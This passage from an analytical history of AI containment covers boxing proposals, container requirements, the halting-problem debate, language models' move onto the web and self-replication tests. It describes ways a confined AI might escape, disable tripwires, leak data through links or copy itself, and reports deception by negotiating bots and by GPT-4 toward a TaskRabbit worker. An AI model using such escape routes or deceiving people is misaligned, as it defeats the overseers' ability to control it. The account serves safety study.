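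Yampolskiy also grew more sceptical of restrictions in general. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, called it misguided to try to limit harm by constraining an AI's behaviour, and argued instead for systems designed to maximise what humans value. Yampolskiy (2022) went further, arguing that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. He still worked on containers between these two publications, which is consistent with his views if a container only has to hold for a while.

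### Boxing as a supplement to alignment

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much larger audience. It treats boxing as a supplement to alignment. Restricting what a system can do may help while people are still working on its goals, but they still need to get those goals right.

In the book, Bostrom also explains that a system built only to answer questions might have a reason to leave its box, because outside it could acquire more computing power and perhaps control which questions people ask it. He suggested building several slightly different oracles and comparing their answers, which Armstrong had also considered. If a question has 16 possible answers and two lying oracles each pick one of the 15 wrong ones independently and at random, their answers will match one time in 15. With three oracles, all the answers will match one time in 225. These odds are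 of little use if the oracles share a goal that gives them all a reason to tell the same lie, as Armstrong recognised when he asked for different motivations.

Bostrom also suggested a tripwire, a monitor that shuts the system down when it appears to behave dangerously. Babcock and colleagues point out that an AI with full control of its hardware might remove the tripwire or work around it. Besides blocking escape, a container can make other safety measures more dependable. Barriers inside it could protect the tripwire and keep the AI from learning how it works.

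A rough calculation shows how much a box reduces risk when used as a supplement. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training has given a system dangerous goals, and a 20% chance that such a system escapes its box. The chance of a dangerous escape is then 2%, a fifth of what it would be without the box. But the 20% must be the chance of escape when a system is trying to leave, and a box that has held a cooperative system for years provides little evidence about that.

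The right kind of box also depends on what the system is good at. Babcock and colleagues use Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers", such as hacking, social manipulation and technology research, to work out how a system might escape. A system skilled at hacking might exploit flaws in the software, and disconnecting it from the network makes this harder. Disconnection does very little to stop a skilled manipulator from getting the staff to help.

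Turchin (2021) later combined the known boxing ideas into an idealised design with several levels of defence, modelled on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants. Turchin reports that people consider boxing a low-quality solution, but thinks effective confinement, used as an additional measure, could stop some treacherous systems.

### Containers for testing

Chalmers, Armstrong and Yampolskiy had mostly worried about superintelligence. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) focused more on the first systems of roughly human ability, which the three researchers expected to appear in an experiment, possibly by surprise. They wanted a container in which such a system could be tested safely and the results trusted.

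Their example is an AI trained to get high scores in the game *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them skip levels and even run their own code. To the AI, these bugs are part of its world, and using them raises the score. If it keeps finding such bugs, it may eventually be running code on a server, where it might discover the internet and what the authors call "other games of Mario suffering from low scores".

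Vinge's analogy assumes that the prisoner wants to be free. The Mario example does not need that assumption, because the system has no wish to leave and only pursues what its training rewarded. The example also suggests a reply to the argument that a game-playing program searches only among legal moves. A sufficiently observant program may find moves that its designers did not know were in the game.

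Researchers test such a system to find out whether it is dangerous, but if it is, the tests themselves may be unsafe. An AI that knows about a test would also probably try to pass it, even if it lacks the property the test measures. This is a weakness in Chalmers's plan to watch the systems and release the benign ones, because dangerous systems would also behave well under observation.

The container therefore has to do much more than block the internet. Babcock and colleagues list six requirements:

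- It closes every input and output channel that the developers did not intend.
- It protects the logs, so that they record what the AI actually computed.
- It runs reliable checks that can shut the AI down.
- It lets researchers repeat a run exactly.
- It restores the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- It prevents separate experiments from communicating with each other.

An air gap helps mainly with the first of these. The authors warn that it is harder to maintain than it sounds, because developers may create connections to get around technical problems.

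They found no existing software that met all six requirements. They proposed layering several different barriers, with alarms that give the developers time to stop the AI between one layer and the next. In 2017 they reported that critical flaws had come to light within the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtual machine product they had examined. This makes Armstrong's view that people more or less knew how to build the box look too optimistic, at least for a box made of software.

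### The price of strict containment

Safety measures can make an AI less useful. A system that answers only yes or no can't explain its reasoning, write a program or discuss a design. Restricting what an AI learns can also limit its usefulness. Babcock and colleagues note that an AI needs information about people's preferences to learn to serve them, but the same information would help it manipulate them. Researchers disagree about how much information is too much. Yudkowsky has speculated that a superintelligent mind could work out a great deal about the world from very little data, while Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that it would need a lot of gradual observation.

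Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by what they cost the developer. Their two papers together give roughly this scale:

| Level | Cost to the developer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Comparable to adopting a software library | Virtual machines, firewalls, sandboxes, an off switch within reach |
| Medium | Noticeable, but within the same order of magnitude | Preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs; independent live supervision; specialised hardware |
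| Heavy | A severe loss of performance, ease of development or usefulness | A few yes/no answers; computing on data that stays encrypted; a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

Earlier work focused on heavy containment, which makes sense if the AI is superintelligent and any theoretical weakness might be fatal. The 2016 paper says that these measures "seem too burdensome to be implemented by competitive AI projects", and the 2017 guidelines add that anyone who used them would fall behind. Vinge had made the same objection to built-in rules in 1993. If the objection is right, the most capable system may also be the least securely contained.

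The authors looked for the best protection that developers would actually use. Suppose a strict measure removes 90% of the risk wherever developers adopt it, but only a tenth of them do. If every developer contributes equally to the risk, the measure removes 9% of the total. An easier measure that removes 40% of the risk and is acceptable to four-fifths of developers removes 32%.

Easy-to-use containment is also useful in case of an unexpected breakthrough. Researchers who think their project is well short of human-level AI are unlikely to accept heavy restrictions, but they may leave a convenient sandbox switched on. If the system turns out to be more capable than they expected, they then have some chance of noticing before it gets out.

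But most of the risk may come from a few leading developers with the most capable systems, in which case widespread use of light containment elsewhere would accomplish little. Babcock and colleagues doubted that light measures would be enough for systems that had shown they could improve themselves. Their case for light containment is therefore strongest for early and accidental breakthroughs, and considerably weaker for an intelligence explosion. To guard against an explosion, the leading developers would have to accept greater burdens together, or one of them would need a large enough lead to withstand the delay.

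Stricter rules don't always make a container safer, either. The 2017 guidelines warn that if a container is usable only up to a point, a researcher who reaches that point may break something essential to get the work done. Developers may also start ignoring a tripwire that gives too many false alarms. A moderate restriction that staff keep in place can protect better than a severe one they quietly bypass, so the guidelines call for container designers to work with AI researchers and fit the tools those researchers already use.

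Babcock and colleagues wanted to begin work on a container at once, because secure software takes years of development and independent review. They thought there was probably enough time, since an AI capable enough to need one might still be decades away.

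## 2020 to 2021: the claim that containment is impossible

Babcock and colleagues expected a good container to take years of work. In January 2021, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*) argued that nobody could ever build a complete one. The argument starts from a theorem about computer programs that Alan Turing proved in 1936, rather than from guesses about how clever or persuasive a machine might become. If no container can work, an air gap can't work either.

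### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that starts at 10 and subtracts 1 until it reaches 0 stops after ten steps. If it adds 1 instead, it never reaches 0, so it never stops. Other programs are much harder to judge. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It stops only if such a number exists, and mathematicians have worked on that question since 1742.

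The halting problem is to find a general checker, a program that can always tell correctly whether any given program will stop on a given input. Turing showed that no such checker can exist. If one did, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer. The program would run forever if the answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "runs forever", so the checker would be wrong either way. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare the checker to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails as soon as one author looks up her own book and does the opposite of what is listed.

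Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no procedure answers every case correctly in finite time. Many individual cases may still be easy, like the countdown from 10.

### How the proof works

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans and lets it act otherwise.

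They split the containment problem in two. The harming problem is to find a function Harm(R, D) that correctly determines whether running R on D will harm humans. The control problem is to find a function Control(R, D) that uses this result to disable harmful runs and allow all others.

To show that Harm cannot exist, they write a short program, HaltHarm. It takes any program T, with an input I, and carries out two steps in order:

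1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a program that harms people and takes a finite time.

HaltHarm reaches its second step only if T stops. If T is the search through the even numbers, HaltHarm harms people if the search finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes, and not otherwise. A Harm function that could correctly classify HaltHarm would therefore settle a problem in pure mathematics. Because T can be any program, the same function would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no Harm function can be right in every case. No Control function can be either, because anyone could tell whether a run was harmful by checking whether the function allowed it.

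This covers all possible programs, whereas a developer has one AI system to worry about. To apply it to a single system, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program and that its instructions include at least one that harms humans. Somebody could then give that system T and I as input, and no procedure could tell, for every input, whether the system would do harm. They conclude that no single algorithm solves every instance of the containment problem.

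### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge, replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 proof that no general procedure can decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property, if some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers study particular programs, and some of these are easy to judge, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

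Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that formal verification, or mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They reject it for superintelligence because a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change has to take in the state of the world and can't operate under such restrictions.

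CSER answers that even an AI better than people at everything they routinely do would not need to run arbitrary programs, and that its designers could build it not to. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Such a man could in principle work through any program by hand, but he has reasons for the ones he chooses.

CSER is right about the logic. The proof needs a system that runs whatever program it receives and then does harm if that program ends, but a system that can run any program need not behave that way. The reply rebuts the claim that containment is impossible, though it doesn't show that anyone can verify a real AI system. A language model's behaviour comes from training, not from code that someone wrote line by line. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls their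 unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

Recursive self-improvement weakens the reply further. If an AI system writes its own successors, its developer has to judge a series of programs that no person designed to be easy to check. The developer could refuse every successor that lacks a proof of safety, but might then have to refuse nearly all of them.

### Finite machines

Turing's theorem is about machines with unlimited memory, but every real computer has a limited amount. A computer with M bits of memory can be in at most 2^M states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same loop forever. A checker can therefore run it for 2^M steps, and if it hasn't stopped by then, it never will.

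That makes the halting problem decidable for real computers, but the method is useless because even 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, have about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues reply that checking one computer takes a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it. This somewhat misplaces the difficulty, which is time rather than memory. Counting to 2^M takes only about M extra bits, so a computer twice the size has enough memory for the check but would never finish it.

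Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar concession about program size, though they don't discuss finite memory. Their example is the busy beaver, the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general procedure can recognise busy beavers, but people can settle the question for any fixed size, using methods that must grow more complicated without limit as the size increases. When the paper was written, mathematicians had exact answers only for machines with fewer than five internal states. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024, including a few dozen tiny programs that no one had been able to analyse for decades.

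The halting problem also concerns programs that could run forever, and an AI system may not be one of them. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the same paper, point out that a neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each output, so it always stops. An agent, however, may run in a loop until the model produces a stop signal, which might never come. Limiting the number of steps ensures that the agent stops too. Somebody could then, in principle, try every possible input and check the results, but the number of inputs doubles with each additional bit, so nobody could do this even for prompts one sentence long. Melo and colleagues also stress that a system that always halts may still be misaligned.

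### Barriers that do not have to recognise harm

An air gap blocks everything without checking whether a program is harmful, so HaltHarm can't cause a wrong answer. By the paper's definition, an air gap isn't containment, because a containable machine must be free to act whenever it would do no harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues do mention complete isolation, for example in a metal cage like the one Armstrong suggested. They object that people would then forgo the enormous potential benefits of superintelligence. This objection is much like the one Babcock and colleagues had raised against heavy containment, and it does not rely on Turing's work.

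The proof itself relies on isolation. Alfonseca and colleagues have to assume that running T harms nobody, "as a Turing machine is isolated from the external world", because otherwise HaltHarm could do harm before its second step. They also require the Harm function to simulate a dangerous program without affecting the outside world. Their Turing machine is a mathematical abstraction, so this doesn't show that a real air gap holds. A real computer may have covert channels and staff who read its output. Once people act on that output, somebody has to judge whether it is harmful, which is the problem the air gap had avoided.

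The theorem also does not rule out some barriers that do depend on judging what a program does. A guard could let T run indefinitely and block HarmHumans() if the program reaches it, without knowing in advance whether it will. Melo and colleagues propose a similar filter, in which a judge function examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless substitute. They consider writing the judge function the main difficulty. In the proof, the harmful instruction is labeled, but an agent's request to upload a file may look the same whether the file contains a bug report or a company secret.

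Operators can also set a deadline and keep the system locked up if they haven't cleared it by then. This addresses a concern that Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, raises in the Max Planck Society's press release on the study, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. He says that if the containment algorithm gave no answer, people would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the harmful AI. Alfonseca and colleagues expect approximate methods to leave some positive error rate, however small, but all of the errors can be refusals of harmless programs. For that, the checker must approve only what it can prove safe, and a successful trial run is not proof. An air gap is the extreme version of this policy because it refuses every program.

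The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to sophisticated filters than to crude barriers. No software that picks out harmful actions can be right about every possible program, but a developer only has to rely on such software if the system is connected to the internet.

### The press account

In a press release, the Max Planck Society said the team had shown that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". The release mentions cutting such a system off from the internet, and the Society's only objection there is that this would make the system less powerful and less useful. Further down, the release describes the result more accurately, saying that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world.

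The exaggeration came partly from the paper's own title, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, and not only from journalists. The paper's discussion is more careful. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs on connected machines without any formal guarantee of safety, and are confident for practical purposes that their phones will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that such confidence would be justified for superintelligence, but say that computability theory can't settle whether it would be.

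That admission is important because the proof does not depend on how intelligent a system is. HaltHarm has two steps and no intelligence. The technology site Synced (2021) reports that Alfonseca believes it will also be impossible to fully control AI of merely human ability. He may be right, but the theorem applies equally to phone apps, so it gives no special reason to fear more intelligent programs. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, covered an earlier version of the work and cautioned that it was "all theory, not a guarantee about the future material state of the world".

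People continue to make this argument. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use the halting problem to argue that perfect alignment is "mathematically unattainable", and recommend a mixture of competing AI agents instead. Haider defines complete control as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements, and writes that the halting problem and other limits "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment". Prisons, however, hold people without guards being able to predict what they will do next.

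### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy (2020) argued in a preprint, *On Controllability of AI*, that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. The argument was published in a journal in 2022. The preprint combines his own short proofs, theorems from other fields and many quoted opinions, three kinds of evidence that carry very different weight.

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at the gym without being told to, because the passenger would benefit from exercise. He claims that none of the four can guarantee both safety and human control.

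His argument about explicit control rests on a paradox. If someone orders the AI to "Disobey!", it can't follow the order, because obeying it would mean disobeying it. This proves that no machine can carry out every sentence phrased as a command. But a calculator that can't divide by zero is still under its owner's control, and an operator whose machine stops when told to stop loses little if the machine can't carry out "Disobey!".

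Another proof is meant to show that no person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition. At most, this rules out predicting every decision. A beginner playing a chess program can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. People confining an AI need to know whether it can escape, and they might know that without being able to follow its plans.

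Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem. He accepts that safety researchers are right in theory when they say they can design a particular AI instead of testing an arbitrary one, but he doubts that this will happen. About 10,000 people attend a leading machine learning conference and perhaps 100 go to its safety workshop, so he puts the chance that safety-minded researchers build the first general AI at about 1%. If they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, the chance rises to about 9%, and he concludes that there is a 91% chance of having to deal with an arbitrary AI.

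Workshop attendance is a poor guide to who will build AI. The reasoning is also mistaken, because a program written by engineers who never think about safety is still a particular program, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out examining it. The estimate may be evidence of how carefully people will build AI, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem applies.

Yampolskiy then surveys results from 13 fields, including control theory, economics and physics. Many are sound theorems that don't address containment. Arrow's theorem, for example, shows that no voting system can combine people's rankings in a way that meets a short list of reasonable conditions. That is an obstacle to building an AI that serves everybody's values at once, but it has no bearing on whether an AI can escape confinement. Yampolskiy admits that he is "forced to cherry-pick quotes" and urges readers to consult the originals.

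In his section on containment, he reports a "general consensus" among researchers that confinement can't last, and cites Chalmers's view that a perfect seal is impossible or pointless. He offers no new proof but reproduces the one by Alfonseca and colleagues, which he notes holds "only for arbitrary programs".

The opinions Yampolskiy collects on control in general vary widely. One writer puts the chance of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at about 80% after allowing for other people's doubts. Another gives humanity about a 1% chance of solving a harder version of the problem within 20 years, and calls this a snap judgement. Yampolskiy finds no rigorous argument on either side, which is a fair criticism of the optimists but applies equally to the pessimists.

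He tries to break the tie by placing the burden of proof on anyone who claims that control is possible. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to build, since people expect engineers to show that a bridge will stand before traffic crosses it, but it isn't evidence that control is impossible. A Scientific American article nevertheless cites the 2022 version of his paper and declares "We now know there is no solution" to the control problem.

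Yampolskiy's conclusions also depend on a very high standard. He asks whether people can control a superintelligence permanently and with complete certainty, and says that partial safety does not exist when humanity's survival is at stake. Yet he ends by saying that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, and he describes restricted environments as temporary measures at best. Babcock and colleagues wanted only a temporary container, which none of his proofs rules out.

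## 2017 to 2025: language models are connected to the web

While theorists argued about whether anyone could contain a superintelligent machine, developers were building far weaker systems. Nobody appears to have documented a case between 2017 and 2025 in which a developer kept a real system offline for fear that it would improve itself, though there may have been one, since companies don't publish all their reasons. In the best-known apparent examples, the developers gave other reasons, and they increased their main products' access to the web over the same years.

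### Facebook's negotiating bots

In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained chatbots to bargain with each other, and the bots drifted away from ordinary English. According to Fortune (2026), a bot might write "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it would take three items and leave the rest. This can happen when training rewards bots only for the deals they reach, because nothing in the training then keeps their sentences readable.

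The Telegraph and other newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down after they invented their own language, and many reports suggested that it had acted out of fear. Fortune calls this false. The researchers changed the experiment's settings because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and the research continued. *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own* (Sneha, 2017) reports a correction from Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, who said the team had reprogrammed the bots to use only English.

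Even the false story was about people who switched off a conversation they could no longer follow, not about self-improvement or the internet.

One result of the experiment does matter for containment. Netimperative quotes the team's finding that the bots learned to feign interest in something they didn't want so that they could later give it up as a "compromise". Training had rewarded this deception because it led to better deals. The deception is a better reason for concern than the bots' strange grammar, but it was no reason to think that they could escape or redesign themselves.

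### GPT-2 and the decision to withhold a model

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but declined to release the full version. The model had 1.5 billion weights and had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the decision to concern about malicious use. It lists the risks that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages, but it does not list self-improvement.

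OpenAI instead released the model in stages, to give people time to study each version before the next. It first published a version about 8% of the full size, followed in May by one about a quarter of the full size, while sharing the larger versions with selected partners. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI later judged the approach worth repeating because it had helped the company anticipate misuse.

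OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it was worried about what people would do with it, and took no special precautions against the model itself. Isolating a model also keeps the file from spreading, but is meant to guard against what the model might do.

The episode also showed that one developer can achieve little by holding back a model. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that other researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model before OpenAI released it. The company had found no malicious use of the versions already available.

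### WebGPT and the first judgement of the risk

In 2021, OpenAI trained versions of its language model GPT-3 to answer questions by using a text-only browser on the live web (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021, *WebGPT*). At each step, the model receives a written summary that includes the question and part of the current page, and it replies with a single command. It can search with Bing, follow a link, scroll, find or quote a passage, go back, or stop. A program carries out the command and writes a new summary, which is the model's only memory of what it has done. After at most 100 actions, the model writes an answer based on the passages it has quoted.

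The researchers chose Bing over a fixed collection of documents, which several earlier systems had used, because it was already very good and covered many up-to-date pages. This left them free to work on how the model used a search engine. People preferred their best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. The quoted passages made the answers easier to check.

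Nakano and colleagues warn that a model with live web access and the ability to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. The model could discover this during reinforcement learning even if no human had demonstrated it. If the answer then scored well, training would make the model more likely to do it again.

The WebGPT paper nevertheless judged the risk that the model would exploit real-world side effects to be "very low", partly because the model could only send search queries and follow existing links, so it could not edit anything directly. A capable enough system might still find a way to gain further powers, but WebGPT seemed far below that level.

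The training method also bears on the risk. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, then used about 16,000 comparisons between pairs of answers to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They could use its scores to adjust the browsing model through reinforcement learning, or generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning helped somewhat, but it added little when they also picked the best of several answers, so they left it out of the three models they evaluated most closely. Those three models therefore did not have the kind of training that might reinforce the Wikipedia trick, but the team had trained others that way with live web access.

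The best version made 64 attempts at each question, with up to 100 actions per attempt, so a single answer could involve up to 6,400 actions on the live web. No one could have supervised all of those by hand, so safety depended almost entirely on the short list of commands.

That list was a real protection, but information could still go out through the search queries, which the model wrote itself and which went to Microsoft. Web addresses can carry information too. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, so an attacker can use an address to extract private data from an agent. WebGPT could follow only existing links, and it had access to little besides the question and public pages, so it had far less to leak than an agent that can read its user's email.

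The second reason would hold only while models remained weak, as Nakano and colleagues recognised. They wrote that as models become more capable, developers should face a greater burden of proof before giving them web access, "even at train time", and suggested using tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early. There was very little experimental evidence to cite in 2021, and they cited *Crystal Society*, a science-fiction novel by Max Harms, on how a system might gain further powers, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the risks of much more capable models.

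There was also a safety argument for connecting weak models early. If a weak model cheats, its developers can learn about the fault with little harm done. A weaker model with web access may also be as useful as a cleverer one without it, and is probably safer, because a model would need to be clever to defeat its barriers.

This argument is reasonable for a single weak model, but it leaves out what happens afterwards. Once a developer's products and research tools depend on the live web, disconnecting them becomes expensive, and the developer must choose to do so just as the models are becoming more useful. Developers can also learn from early failures only about the problems that weak models can reveal.

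### ChatGPT launches offline, then goes online

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without web browsing. John Schulman, who worked on both WebGPT and ChatGPT, gave a reason other than caution in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said WebGPT had shown that people want to ask follow-up questions, so its successor should be conversational. The team built browsing into the new assistant but later gave it less emphasis because the model's internal knowledge "was so good" that browsing was not the most interesting feature.

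Staff also debated whether to launch then, and some wanted to wait for GPT-4, which OpenAI was already developing with web browsing, according to an account on the site Techyes (2024). The same account mentions that Facebook had just taken its Galactica chatbot offline. Facebook withdrew Galactica from the public because it had generated false research, though the withdrawal is also easy to misread as a precaution against self-improvement.

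ChatGPT could not browse the web and its training data ended in September 2021, so by early 2023 it knew nothing of the previous year's events. In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services. Fortune (2023) reports that OpenAI released live browsing in June and soon withdrew it because it was bypassing paywalls and privacy settings. The company restored it in late September for paying customers and said everybody else would get it soon. OpenAI announced the change on LinkedIn and X, without a blog post.

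In 2023 OpenAI disconnected a widely used model from the live web, but to protect publishers and website owners. It responded to the more dramatic fear, that a model might copy itself, by having outside testers check whether GPT-4 could do so before its release. It then connected the model to the web anyway.

### An air-gapped GPT-4 for intelligence agencies

In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it had put a version of GPT-4 on a cloud air-gapped from the internet, for US intelligence agencies. This was the closest thing to the isolation that earlier writers had imagined. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive responsible, told Bloomberg News that it was the company's first isolated version. According to the Bloomberg article, carried by the Bangkok Post, it was also the first time a major large language model had run fully separated from the internet.

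The purpose was to protect secrets. The agencies wanted help analysing classified material but feared it might leak or hackers might steal it. Microsoft also made the model static, so that it could read files without learning from them. Chappell explained that otherwise the model might absorb information from one person's questions and "somehow reveal" it.

OpenAI described a similar threat in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, saying it expected sophisticated outside attackers with strategic aims to pursue its technology. In both cases, the barriers were meant to keep people from stealing something valuable.

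Whatever the reason for building it, the air gap around Microsoft's system, if it holds, stops the model from sending its weights over the internet as well as stopping a spy from downloading secret files. The project also showed that an isolated model can still be useful. The system was already answering questions and writing code, and Chappell estimated that about 10,000 people could in theory use it.

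But Microsoft had spent 18 months on the work, which included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa, and the system still needed security testing and official approval. Its users also only needed answers from a finished model. Developing a new model behind an air gap would be much harder, because researchers constantly change the software and data. The Microsoft project is good evidence that a developer can isolate a model in use, but much weaker evidence that a developer can isolate one during research.

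### From reading pages to acting on them

WebGPT could follow links but could not fill in forms. Researchers soon built agents that could. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) describes tests of an agent on live websites. The researchers noticed that it could generate harmful actions and were particularly concerned about financial transactions, form submissions and access to personal profiles, so a person checked every action before it ran.

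Having a person check each action works for a small study but not for training or for a product with millions of users. If each check takes ten seconds, a million actions require nearly 2,800 hours. Developers who wanted agents to do more had to rely on software to restrict the agents, training to make them behave, or customers to intervene when something looked wrong.

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a commercial agent that could use websites through its own browser, and in March Anthropic gave Claude web search. A later ChatGPT agent could fill out and submit forms and upload or download files, according to a summary of OpenAI's documentation by the vendor Magic Mirror Security. The agent paused and handed control back to the user when a site required a password or other sensitive information. That is a sensible precaution against misuse of an account, but many harmful actions,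 such as submitting false information through a public form, don't require a password.

By then, the first of the two reasons for calling WebGPT's risk very low no longer applied to the newest products. Nakano and colleagues had limited WebGPT's commands so that it could not submit forms directly, but the newer agents could.

### What the connection was for

Developers had strong practical reasons to accept these risks. The simplest was that a web search could find current information in seconds, such as that morning's train times, which more training could not provide. Customers would also pay for web access, and OpenAI offered browsing to paying customers first. Many people value an assistant that can book a table or compare prices more than one that can only describe how to do it.

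The live web also gave developers realistic practice tasks. An agent has to cope with crowded pages, broken links and forms that reject an entry, and real websites supply all of these without developers having to build convincing imitations. But live sites change, and if a page is different on the second attempt, researchers may not be able to tell whether the agent has improved or the task has become easier. A stored copy gives every attempt the same starting point, which is close to what Babcock and colleagues wanted when they asked for exactly repeatable tests.

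Developers published little about their use of live internet access in training after WebGPT, so its extent is hard to establish. The clearest evidence comes from their later decisions to restrict it. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. In October, it said it had removed live access during training, according to a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, which implies that at least some of its frontier models had such access before. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes a cutoff which implies that at least some of Anthropic's models had live access during testing.

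Internet access was attractive partly because it was convenient for staff. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) describes posts from September 2026 by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who was tired of getting five to ten comments on nearly every post telling him to simply unplug the models. He replied that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the training environments. That makes disconnection difficult, but it doesn't show that the models need the live web to learn. OpenAI now says they don't need it for training or for most testing.

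The 2021 WebGPT paper judged its model far too weak to extend its access, even from inside a browser. That was reasonable for a model with GPT-3's abilities and a handful of commands, but the judgement can't be relied on for current systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July 2026 the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into another company's systems.

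## 2023 to 2026: tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves

The judgement about WebGPT was based only on argument. Starting with GPT-4, testers gave language models a command line and measured how far the models could get in copying themselves.

### The stages of self-replication

A model has to get through five stages to copy itself and keep the copy running:

1. Obtaining the weights, by taking them from its developer's computers or, if the developer has published them, by downloading them.
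2. Obtaining hardware, by renting a machine or breaking into one.
3. Installing a copy, which means putting the weights and the surrounding agent program on the new machine and starting both.
4. Paying for the copy, unless the hardware is stolen.
5. Avoiding removal by the machine's owner, an internet provider or the police.

Even a working copy spreads only if, on average, it makes more than one further copy before somebody removes it. If it makes n attempts in that time, and each succeeds with probability s, the average number of new copies is

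R = n × s

The population grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. For it to grow, each copy has to make more than three attempts before its removal if the success rate is one in three, or more than a thousand if the rate is one in a thousand. Most tests have measured the success rate, s, against easy targets and provide very little information about n, the number of attempts a copy makes before its removal.

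### Early tests of separate skills

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became the independent organisation METR. The team ran the model as an agent to test whether, with a rented server, a little money and an account with a language model service, it could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become harder to stop. OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with the model, says GPT-4 was ineffective at this but gives no number of trials or success rate.

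The testers did not have the final version of the model and did not train it for these tasks, so they may have underestimated its abilities. They also did not test whether the agent could copy the model's weights. Its copies would have sent their requests to the language model service, whose operator could have stopped them all by closing an account.

In the best-known episode from the test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The episode is mainly evidence about deception, but it is somewhat relevant to copying because server providers also check who their customers are.

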